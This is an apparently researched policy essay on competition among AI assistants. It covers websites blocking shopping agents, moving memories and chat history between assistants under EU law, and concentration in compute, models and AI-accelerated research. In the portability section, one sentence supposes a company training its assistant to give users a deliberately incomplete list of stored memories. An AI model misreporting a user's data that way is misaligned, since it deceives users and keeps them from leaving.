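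The August ruling helps the traveller only a little. An agent in her laptop's browser could probably change her flight if United didn't detect it. But United is based in Chicago, where courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and the airline could penalise her under its frequent-flyer rules.

### The platforms' case for refusing

Websites have good reason to want to know who is visiting, because an agent that hides what it is looks much like a criminal using a stolen password. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them. That may be true, but Amazon can't easily check it and may have to deal with the customer if something goes wrong.

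Agents can also burden a site or interfere with other customers. In October 2026 The Verge found that Muse could reserve items at The RealReal, which sells second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart (Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*). A person could do the same, but would soon tire of it. When a shop has only one of each handbag, a few hundred agents doing this continuously could stop anyone else from buying.

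Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts that revenue at $68 billion in the previous year, about a tenth of Amazon's total. If agents that ignored advertisements took over a fifth of its shopping, and advertising fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $14 billion a year. Amazon denies that protecting this revenue is its motive and says it wants to prevent a worse shopping experience. Lost advertising is a real cost, but it is a weaker reason for a ban than fraud, since many shoppers would be glad to skip sponsored results. Amazon could charge agents a fee instead of banning them.

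Responsibility for mistakes is harder to settle. If an agent orders the wrong size, the shop may have to pay for the return even though the agent's maker caused the error. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a small restaurant but less convincing for Amazon, which many sellers can't avoid and which has its own agent, "Buy for Me", for purchases from other retailers (PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*).

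### How websites keep agents out

The mildest way for a platform to turn away an assistant is to add a line to robots.txt, a file sites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. In November 2025 Amazon used this method against the agent that fetches live web pages for ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such a request isn't legally binding and agents can ignore it.

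A website can also block visitors that identify themselves as agents, or look for signs of automation, such as unusually fast clicking, and respond with a warning or a puzzle meant for people. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, has a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages.

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

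Apetrei describes a range of policies at other retailers. eBay bans agents that place orders without human review, and in November it blocked Muse from at least some listings. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings to shopping agents. These examples show that blocking is a serious obstacle at some large retailers, but they don't show how common it is across the web.

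Blocking can work even when it is imperfect. Suppose a site has a 5% chance of detecting an agent on each visit and bans it permanently when it does. A single purchase would succeed 95% of the time, but an agent that checked prices once a day would have only a 21% chance of lasting 30 days.

However, a website that blocks agents will also turn away some people. Suppose its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of human visitors:

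| Agents' share of 100,000 visits | Agents blocked | People blocked by mistake | People as a share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |

While agents are rare, a third of the blocked visitors are people, many of whom may have wanted to buy something. As agents become common, the detector wrongly blocks fewer people for each agent it stops, but the site also turns away far more potential sales. A small shop might then have to let agents in. Amazon is more likely to keep blocking them, because many people would rather shop there themselves than go elsewhere.

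### Who wins a contest of blocking

Unauthorised access therefore puts the most pressure on platforms that already have a reason to welcome agents, such as shops with many competitors. A gatekeeper can refuse agents, sue their makers and offer its own assistant instead. In May 2026 Amazon began putting AI answers from its Alexa for Shopping in its search results by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

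The contest also favours large assistant companies over small ones. Perplexity has fought a lawsuit for more than a year, which few start-ups could afford. Meta or OpenAI can offer a retailer millions of shoppers in return for access. PYMNTS reports that Amazon has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in the future. If Amazon makes agreements with two or three large companies and blocks everyone else, shoppers will have more choice than they do now, but it will be harder for new assistants to enter the market.

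The design that did best in court, an agent running on the user's own device, has another weakness on phones. An agent in a laptop's browser needs no permission from the maker of the operating system, but a phone agent that operates other companies' apps needs access that Google or Apple controls, though regulators have ordered Google to open Android in Europe. An agent in the cloud avoids the phone's restrictions, but its maker can't use the argument that won Perplexity its appeal. A small assistant company may therefore have to choose between depending on a phone platform and taking a greater legal risk.

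Even so, unauthorised access lets a newcomer show that people want its assistant before any platform has agreed to work with it, as Comet did on Amazon while the courts considered its case. It also makes total refusal more expensive, since a platform has to keep paying for detection and lawyers. This may push some platforms to offer agents an official connection, where they can at least set limits and charge fees.

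Honest identification would answer many of the platforms' concerns, but at present it makes an agent easier to block. There will be little reason for an agent to identify itself as long as websites can refuse it just for being an agent. Changing that would take a law or a contract that requires agents to identify themselves and requires the most important platforms to admit those that meet published conditions. Neither better models nor the August ruling can provide that protection.

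## Can people take their history with them when they switch assistants?

People can take much of their history with them, but not all of it. Users can download their conversations from the largest assistants, and some assistants can import a written list of another's saved memories. But users have to reconnect their accounts themselves, and they may lose preferences that the old assistant inferred but never recorded. EU law entitles users to a copy of their data but does not require the new assistant's provider to accept it.

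### What an assistant accumulates

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists five sources ChatGPT can draw on: past conversations, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Vonk's *Which AI assistant?* (2026) describes similar features in Claude, Gemini, Grok, and Perplexity.

Saved facts and instructions are plain text, so they are easy to copy. But instructions may need rewriting, because people often write them to correct a particular model's tendencies. They may also be too long for the new assistant. Perplexity accepts up to 8,000 characters within a project, while ChatGPT accepts 1,500 on its free plan and 5,000 on paid ones.

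Inferred preferences are harder to move. If the traveller has turned down six early flights, ChatGPT may stop suggesting them without storing a written reason. OpenAI says that what ChatGPT takes from past chats can change over time, and that the summary it shows users can leave things out. O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power*, a republished version of Moure and colleagues' article, adds that OpenAI did not let outside developers read a user's memories through an API, even with the user's consent.

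However, a new assistant can read old conversations and work out many of the same preferences. Suppose the traveller has 2,000 conversations of 1,500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. If a model costs $1 per million input tokens, reading everything once costs $3. Raw conversations are therefore more useful to an AI assistant than they would have been to older software, provided the assistant accepts them.

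Files can move too, but the user has to upload them again and rebuild any folders she kept them in. Access to connected accounts can't move, because each service gave permission only to the old assistant. She has to log in to each service again from the new assistant, which works only if the service lets that assistant connect.

### The tools on offer in 2026

| Assistant | Taking history out | Bringing history in |
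|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A ZIP file of chats and account data, which can take 7 days to arrive | OpenAI's memory instructions describe no import tool |
| Claude | A download of chats; memories as text | A pasted list of memories |
| Gemini | A download through Google's general export service | A pasted list of memories, and ZIP files of chats |

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describe the same method for importing memories. The user pastes a prompt supplied by the new assistant's company into her old assistant, then pastes the answer into the new one. With Anthropic's prompt, she asks for a list of everything the old assistant has stored or learned about her, in her own words where possible.

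This needs no agreement between the companies, but it relies on the old assistant's model to write a full list. A company that wanted to keep its users could train its model to write a shorter one, and few people would notice.

Google also accepts whole conversations from ChatGPT and Claude, in up to five ZIP files a day of no more than 5 GB each. It promoted both methods in a November post, *ICYMI* (Google, 2026). Meta accepts chat files as well, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). ChatGPT's users can paste a list into an ordinary chat and ask ChatGPT to remember it, but that is more work for anyone with a long history. ChatGPT's competitors have a commercial reason to build better import tools, since they have the most users to win.

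A common file format would make these transfers more reliable. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit supported by Apple, Google and Meta, has written one for messages, context and metadata (Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability*). Small companies are also building their own tools, such as one from Fabric that runs on the user's computer and turns a ChatGPT archive into background information for other agents (Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*, 2026). In the same article, the Initiative worries that companies will go back to using people's data to keep them from leaving.

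### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Suppose the traveller has used ChatGPT for two years and wants to move to Claude. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises her to check first that ChatGPT's memory is on. If it was off, she should turn it on and wait a few hours for ChatGPT to catch up. A slower "thinking" model may also produce a fuller list.

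She runs Anthropic's prompt in ChatGPT, pastes the answer into Claude and checks the entries that Claude creates. She also asks OpenAI for her full archive. The download link expires after 24 hours, OpenAI warns, so she has to watch for the message. Going by the companies' instructions, she can expect roughly this:

| What ChatGPT had | What happens in Claude |
|---|---|
| Her mileage number and preference for aisle seats | Arrive if ChatGPT lists them |
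| "Keep answers short" | Arrives as a memory, or she can paste it into Claude's own instructions |
| Her dislike of early flights, which she never stated | Arrives only if ChatGPT puts it into words |
| Her daughter's birthday | May disappear, because Claude's memory focuses on work |
| Two years of conversations | Stay in the ZIP file, since the memory import takes only text |
| A project with her employer's travel rules | She has to set it up again and upload the files |
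| Access to her calendar and email | She has to connect both again |

Engadget's title is therefore too optimistic. Anthropic calls the import experimental and says Claude may not always absorb what a user imports. Still, the traveller could probably rebook a flight on the first day without explaining much about herself. Someone who used ChatGPT to talk through a long illness would lose more, because the useful context is spread over many conversations and has little to do with work.

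Gemini would have kept her old conversations. But according to Google's instructions in April 2026, the tool was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so she could not have used it in Brussels.

### Which parts companies want to keep

In a letter dated December 7, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion promised to support "interoperable context" so that people can reuse documents, instructions and skills (reusable directions for a task) with any agent (Interoperable Context (2026)). But they write that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one platform.

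That exception covers most of what makes an assistant hard to leave. Privacy is a good reason to keep a user's memories from other people, but not from an assistant she has chosen. The companies have a better argument for protecting details of how their models work, which the letter also mentions. A promise limited to documents and skills would mainly help businesses, since they can keep their knowledge in files that any agent can read.

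In *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, Buttle (2025) argues that Google and OpenAI added memory partly to make switching harder. He compares assistants to phones, where a UK inquiry found that only 8% of recent iPhone buyers had come from Android and 5% of Android buyers from iPhones. The motive is plausible, but memory also improves answers, so a company would have good reason to add it even if nobody ever switched.

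### What European law requires

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a format that software can read. It applies when the company processes the data automatically, based on the person's consent or a contract with them. The company normally has a month to respond. This right applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini regardless of their market share.

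The GDPR's right to data portability has two important gaps. First, it covers only data a person has "provided", which European privacy regulators interpret to include records of what she did, such as her past searches, but not the company's conclusions about her. Article 15 gives her access to those conclusions, but not necessarily in a format another assistant can use. Second, the GDPR requires a direct transfer between companies only where it is technically feasible, and doesn't oblige them to make their systems compatible. The traveller can therefore demand her conversations from OpenAI, but Anthropic doesn't have to import them.

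Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring gatekeepers to give users, and any company a user authorises, free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. If the rule covered an assistant, its provider would have to keep sending new conversations to an authorised rival for as long as the user wanted, so the user could use both assistants with the same history.

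The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission designate virtual assistants, but no assistant was covered by early December 2026. None of the 23 services the Commission had designated by April was a virtual assistant, and on December 8 it added Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services (European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026)).

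The European Commission's *DMA Review* explains that the Digital Markets Act already covers AI features that are an integral part of a designated service. AI answers in Google Search are therefore probably covered, while the separate Gemini app would need its own designation. The Commission is considering whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

The current rules can even favour ChatGPT. With a user's permission, OpenAI can ask for continuous access to her Google search history, but a start-up can't demand the same access to her ChatGPT history.

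On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). From January 2027, the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks, submit to audits and give researchers data, but it creates no right to move a chat history. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) could follow. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, well above the DMA's threshold of 45 million, although the DMA also sets tests for business users and for the company's size.

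The type of designation could affect how much of their history users can take with them. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT is a hybrid, because many conversations involve no web search. If the Commission designated it only as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that Article 6(9) covered searches but not the rest of a user's history. Designating it as a virtual assistant would weaken that argument.

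### What UK open banking achieved

The UK has tried a similar approach with bank accounts. In 2016 its Competition and Markets Authority found that only 3% of personal customers changed banks each year, although the average customer could have saved £92 a year by switching. It ordered the nine largest banks to give other companies access to a customer's account if the customer agreed.

From January 2018 the banks had to provide balances and past transactions and let approved companies start payments, though five of the nine needed extra time. All nine had to use a common technical standard, so a budgeting app could connect to each in much the same way.

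The nine banks paid for the body that wrote the standard and could not charge other companies for basic access. Companies that wanted the data needed approval from the financial regulator and digital certificates to prove their identity. Customers approved each connection by logging in with their bank, so they did not have to share their passwords. Some earlier apps had asked for those passwords and logged in as the customer, much as some AI agents do today.

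Open banking in the UK grew slowly at first. It had about 1 million users after two years and passed 15 million in July 2025. That is equal to more than a quarter of the UK's adult population, though the count may include some people more than once. Many use it to track spending, apply for a loan or pay a tax bill, none of which requires changing banks.

The large banks lost little of the market. The Financial Conduct Authority put the four biggest banks' share of personal current accounts at 68% in 2018 and 64% in 2021. New digital banks' share grew from about 1% to 8%, partly by taking share from smaller banks.

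Even that change wasn't entirely due to open banking. Buttle writes that open banking made switching easy and led directly to digital banks such as Monzo and Revolut, but both companies started in 2015, before open banking existed. A separate service, launched in 2013, moves a customer's regular payments to a new bank.

The UK's experience is good evidence that competitors can share sensitive data securely if someone pays for common standards and checks who receives the data, but much weaker evidence that sharing data breaks up a concentrated market. Telephone number portability had a clearer effect on prices, perhaps because it removed the main obstacle to leaving, while a bank customer who can transfer their transaction history may still see no reason to switch. People probably value their history with an assistant more than their old bank transactions, so portability could have a larger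 effect on assistants.

### More copies of sensitive data

A chat history can reveal someone's health, debts, politics and family quarrels. When people move their history to another assistant, the old company keeps its copy unless they delete it, so a person who tries three assistants may leave the same secrets with three companies. Deleting data also takes work. OpenAI, for example, tells users who want to remove a saved fact to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, and to check their files and connected apps.

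Tech and Social Cohesion warns that an exported history is also a "portable dossier". In a conflict zone, soldiers at a checkpoint could search a phone and read everything its owner had told an assistant. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that reduces some of these risks. It runs on the user's device, flags conversations that may be sensitive, and lets the user remove them before uploading the rest. But it searches only for simple keywords and patterns, and users have to install the programming language Python to run it.

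Direct transfers avoid leaving a file on a phone, but a criminal's app could pose as an assistant and ask for the data. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) proposes that the two companies check each other's security and privacy practices before a transfer. Like Google's certification of assistants, such checks could also keep rivals out.

The Commission and the EU's privacy regulators published draft guidelines in October 2025 on how the DMA and the GDPR apply together. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the draft treats the dangers of portability less seriously than those of sharing search data. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

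### Whether the largest firms gain most

Portability could also help large firms collect more data. A user who moves two years of conversations to Gemini gives Google data that it could otherwise have collected only slowly. Google says in its instructions that it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicts that the import tool will substantially affect advertisers.

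But a larger firm also has more users to lose. Suppose one assistant has 80 users and another has 20, and portability leads 5% of each firm's users to switch to the other. The large firm loses 4 users and gains 1. For the small firm to lose as many users as it gained, 20% of its users would have to leave, four times the large firm's rate. That could happen if the large firm also controlled the phone and kept inviting people to import their history. Portability is therefore more likely to help small firms where rules also limit the use of defaults.

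The EU has dealt with this problem for connected devices such as cars and smart appliances. Its Data Act of 2023 lets users share a device's data with other companies, but not with designated gatekeepers. A similar rule for assistants would stop Google from collecting ChatGPT users' histories, but it would also stop someone who preferred Gemini from taking her history there. A ban on using imported chats for training or advertising without separate consent would protect her data and still let her move it to Gemini.

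## Which sources of power does interoperability not reach?

Interoperability does not reach the chips and data centres that run AI, the money needed to train the best models, or the models that companies keep for their own use. A firm far enough ahead in these could control the field even if every assistant could connect to every phone and website. No firm was that far ahead in late 2026, and older capabilities were becoming cheap very quickly. But the leader's advantage could grow if AI speeds up AI research.

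Suppose the traveller's phone, her calendar and United all accept any assistant, and she can take her history wherever she likes. Her assistant still depends on the companies that supply its model and chips.

### Chips and cloud computing

Three companies control roughly two thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). When capacity is short, they decide which customers have to wait. Suppose a cloud provider can handle 100 requests a second, but its own assistant needs 60 and outside customers need 80. If it split capacity in proportion to need, everyone would get about 71% of what they needed. If it served itself first, outside customers would get only half, and their assistants would be slow at busy times even with full interoperability.

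Building an alternative is extremely expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Nvidia's hold on AI chips may be loosening. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the same quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. OpenAI is also developing hardware for its own workloads. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by its finance chief (Friar, 2026), describes the company's chips, data centres, models, products and devices as one integrated system. Few start-ups could afford to do the same. Some of Nvidia's power may therefore pass to companies that run their own assistants, and these companies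 have more reason than a chip maker to disadvantage a rival assistant.

Chinese suppliers do not yet offer an alternative on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What money buys in a model

In the compatibility model, a difference in quality remains even under full interoperability. How much of that difference money can create depends on where progress comes from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, in many combinations. At the largest scale they tried, newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for newer model designs.

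All the data and methods in this experiment were public, so a newcomer could have had both gains for free. But the leading companies' models use more than a million times as much computing power as Patel and Han's, and those companies also have private data. If data matters as much at that scale, exclusive deals with publishers or access to users' work could protect a lead better than a clever design, which rivals can copy.

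### Models that outsiders can't use

The EU's equal-access rules for phones don't give anyone the right to use a model that its developer hasn't released. OpenAI has published measurements of an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest public model at the time.

Counting the models that firms use only internally can change who appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with one sudden jump. Including its unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. He also quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. Even if customers had the same model, they couldn't use it on the same scale.

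A developer can use an unreleased model to write software, find security flaws or train its next model. But it may have a good reason to delay release, because safety testing takes time. Forcing companies to release every strong model would remove that precaution, so a regulator worried about internal use might do better to limit what companies can do with a model before release.

### How a research lead could grow

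METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying AI-driven research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

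*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which better models do more research work, which produces better models. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any acceleration. It does not rule out a shortage later on.

Faster research does not automatically let the leader pull away. Suppose a leader and a rival both make one unit of progress a month, and any company that reaches level 6 doubles its speed because its models have become useful researchers. The rival starts six months behind:

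| Month | Leader's level | Rival's level | Gap in level | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 months |

The gap in ability doubles, but the rival stays six months behind. This happens whenever a company's rate of improvement depends only on the level it has reached, because the rival then follows the same path later. The delay shrinks if the rival can copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. It grows if the leader keeps its methods secret or uses its profits to buy chips that the rival also needs.

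So far the lead has changed hands. In Epoch AI's record of the models with the highest combined benchmark scores, Google led in March 2025, OpenAI from April, Google again in November and OpenAI again in December. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist has since offered an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed around mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up. If Anthropic just adopted similar training a year later, its recent acceleration is weak evidence of AI doing research. METR's view deserves weight because it had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders can't check most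 of that evidence.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

OpenAI published another kind of evidence in November 2026. It measured "pretraining loss", how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model some text and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss over n tokens is

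−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower figure is better. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, its loss would be about 0.69.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 50% would reach 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% at the new one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times for the acceleration, depending on how one fits the trend.

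The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's models suddenly began to improve faster at this task. They compare OpenAI's models only with one another, so they don't measure its distance from its rivals. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that METR thinks the two series can't be compared directly because the companies used different data.

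Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), objects that loss doesn't depend on this stage. The stage can matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

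*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models hardly improved in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet a version of GPT-5.2 topped Epoch AI's ranking in December 2025. Since OpenAI could evidently regain first place with almost no progress in loss, a steep fall in loss is weak evidence that it will pull far ahead of its competitors. Two broad capability indexes, Epoch AI's and METR's, showed no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss.

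The figures also don't show why loss fell. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. On this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power it already had. That would produce one large jump, whereas AI-driven research could sustain the faster pace. Another year of data from several companies would help distinguish these explanations.

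### Cheap capability and open-weight models

While the best models improve, older abilities become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. In one example, the cost fell much faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

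Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling by factors of 10 to 1,000 a year, and another that found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two mathematics tests. Prices are clearly falling, though, which limits what a leading firm can charge for work that many models can do. A reliable model from last year is probably good enough to change a flight. But finding an unknown security flaw may require the best model available, and someone who needs that model doesn't benefit when older ones get cheaper.

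Open-weight models make those older abilities hard for any one firm to withdraw. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models can be closer to the frontier. The strongest are now Chinese and are still some months behind the best closed models. But if frontier progress has doubled in speed, the same delay leaves open models twice as far behind in ability.

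*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. This is good evidence that developers can build on a model without asking its maker. But the maker doesn't have to publish its next model. Meta released its Llama models openly, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. A copied model stays available after its maker changes strategy, but it gradually falls behind unless somebody keeps training it.

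Open models have also earned little of the revenue. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, or about six times as much revenue per unit of use as open models. Brookings attributes closed models' share mainly to lock-in, but quality may be just as important. Fradkin found that developers on a marketplace where switching was easy still paid more for Claude.

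### Few owners behind many brands

Competing brands can depend on the same few companies. According to Public Knowledge, a consumer group, OpenAI turned to Microsoft because it needed immense computing power. Korinek and Vipra report that Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by November 2024. By early 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google owned about 14% of it. At the time, both investors also sold Anthropic computing power and offered rival assistants. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff found that such deals required AI developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

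A company that owns part of a rival has less reason to compete with it. Suppose a Gemini user is worth $100 a year in profit to Google, and would be worth the same to Anthropic. If she leaves for Claude, Google loses $100 but gets $14 back through its 14% share of Anthropic's profit. If Google also makes $20 by running Claude for her, its net loss is $66. Google still has a strong reason to compete, but it is about a third weaker than if the companies were unconnected.

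Counting brands can understate concentration when several assistants rely on the same cloud company. Twelve assistants of equal size have a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 833. If three cloud companies each host four of them, the HHI for hosting is 3,333. Hosting doesn't give a cloud company control of an assistant's prices or answers, so the higher figure exaggerates its power in normal times. The hosting figure becomes more relevant if the hosts favour their own products or impose similar terms.

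Investors and developers don't always act together, either. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained from scratch without copying abilities from another company's model. Microsoft now has an alternative to OpenAI, and OpenAI could become less dependent on outside suppliers by using its own hardware. Whether these firms are independent depends on who can veto a sale, cut off computing power or see a rival's plans, which a list of shareholdings doesn't reveal.

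### The case for preventing bottlenecks

Brookings argues that governments should stop a few firms from controlling three chokepoints: data, computing power and models. It points to web companies that grew because anyone could use the web's standards, then closed off their own services once they were dominant. It argues that most of AI's economic value will come from applications in fields such as medicine and manufacturing, and that the developers of these applications can't compete if the owner of a chokepoint also wants to control applications.

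Brookings wants portability, interoperability and non-discriminatory access for data. Access to computing power is harder to police because a provider can favour some customers through long contracts, bundles and private prices. Model owners have control through the interface that other software uses. When OpenAI changed its GPT-3.5 interface, hundreds of applications that depended on it faced costly changes.

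Brookings gives a persuasive account of where power could collect, but some of its three chokepoints have more suppliers than others. Many companies supply models of last year's quality, while few can supply huge amounts of computing power. Brookings also offers a principle more than a set of rules, and that principle could support measures with very different costs.

**Equal treatment by cloud and model providers.** Public Knowledge suggests regulating cloud infrastructure somewhat like a utility. Under an equal-treatment rule, a provider short of capacity in the earlier example would have to give outsiders 71% of what they needed, not 50%. A similar rule could stop a model developer from cutting off an assistant company because a rival was about to buy that company, as happened to Windsurf. Regulators would need records of prices, waiting times and refusals, because each customer sees only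 its own. A developer could still keep its strongest model off the market, much as Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones.

The usual objection to sharing is that it discourages investment. Suppose a $100 data centre has an even chance of returning $250 or nothing. Its expected return is $125, so it is worth building. If price regulation cuts the successful return to $190, the expected return falls to $95 and nobody builds it. A rule that only forbids favouritism might cut the successful return to $230, leaving an expected return of $115, which still justifies building. The objection is therefore much stronger against low regulated prices than against equal treatment. It also matters how much investment society wants. Brookings cites a forecast of over $5 trillion in investment in AI data centres by 2030 and asks whether it will improve AI or entrench its owners.

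**Public computing power.** Public Knowledge also proposes public AI systems that could compete with private ones. This looks unrealistic at the frontier, where a programme with $1 billion a year would have about 2.5% of Anthropic's current computing budget. But a public service wouldn't need the best model to act as a backup. It could run open-weight models for schools, auditors and small assistant companies, and the cost of doing so falls quickly.

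Paying companies to use private models is riskier. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a developer may respond to a subsidy by raising its fee by more than the subsidy. If the fee is $10 and the government pays $2 of it, a rise to $13 leaves the customer paying $11. The result depends on the market, and a small subsidy can also leave customers better off.

A government could make companies choose between supplying models and running assistants, much as the 1984 break-up of AT&T separated local telephone lines from long-distance service. Model suppliers would then have no assistant of their own to favour, but users would pay a second profit margin. If a model costs $10 to run and the developer and assistant company each add $5, the user pays $20, while a combined firm might charge $15. Xu and colleagues find that integration benefits users when experience with a particular model is very valuable,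 and can harm them when it isn't, because the combined firm gives up the chance to use a better rival model. This favours breaking up a firm after clear evidence of harm over separating every company in advance.

Blocking a takeover is easier than undoing one, but many AI partnerships are not takeovers. In March 2025 the UK's competition authority found that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Authorities could require firms to report large minority stakes, exclusive supply deals and the hiring of a rival's whole team. They could then remove the most harmful terms, such as those that give access to a competitor's plans, and leave the investment in place.

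Grants and public purchasing could help keep open-weight models close to the frontier. Forcing every developer to be fully open is more likely to backfire. Xu and colleagues describe a developer that charges little at first because customers who learn to use its model tend to stay. If full openness makes leaving too easy, the developer may raise its price while it still has those customers, and the customers may invest less in adapting the model. This problem can disappear when customers can carry their experience over to another model, so portability and common protocols would make an openness rule safer.

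The security objection is more serious. An open-weight model that can find software flaws will help attackers as well as defenders, and its developer can't recall it. Delaying release gives defenders time to repair weaknesses, but it is not a full solution, since open models may match today's best closed models within a year or so. A government could support open models after testing them for specific dangers, and keep equal-treatment rules for those too dangerous to publish.

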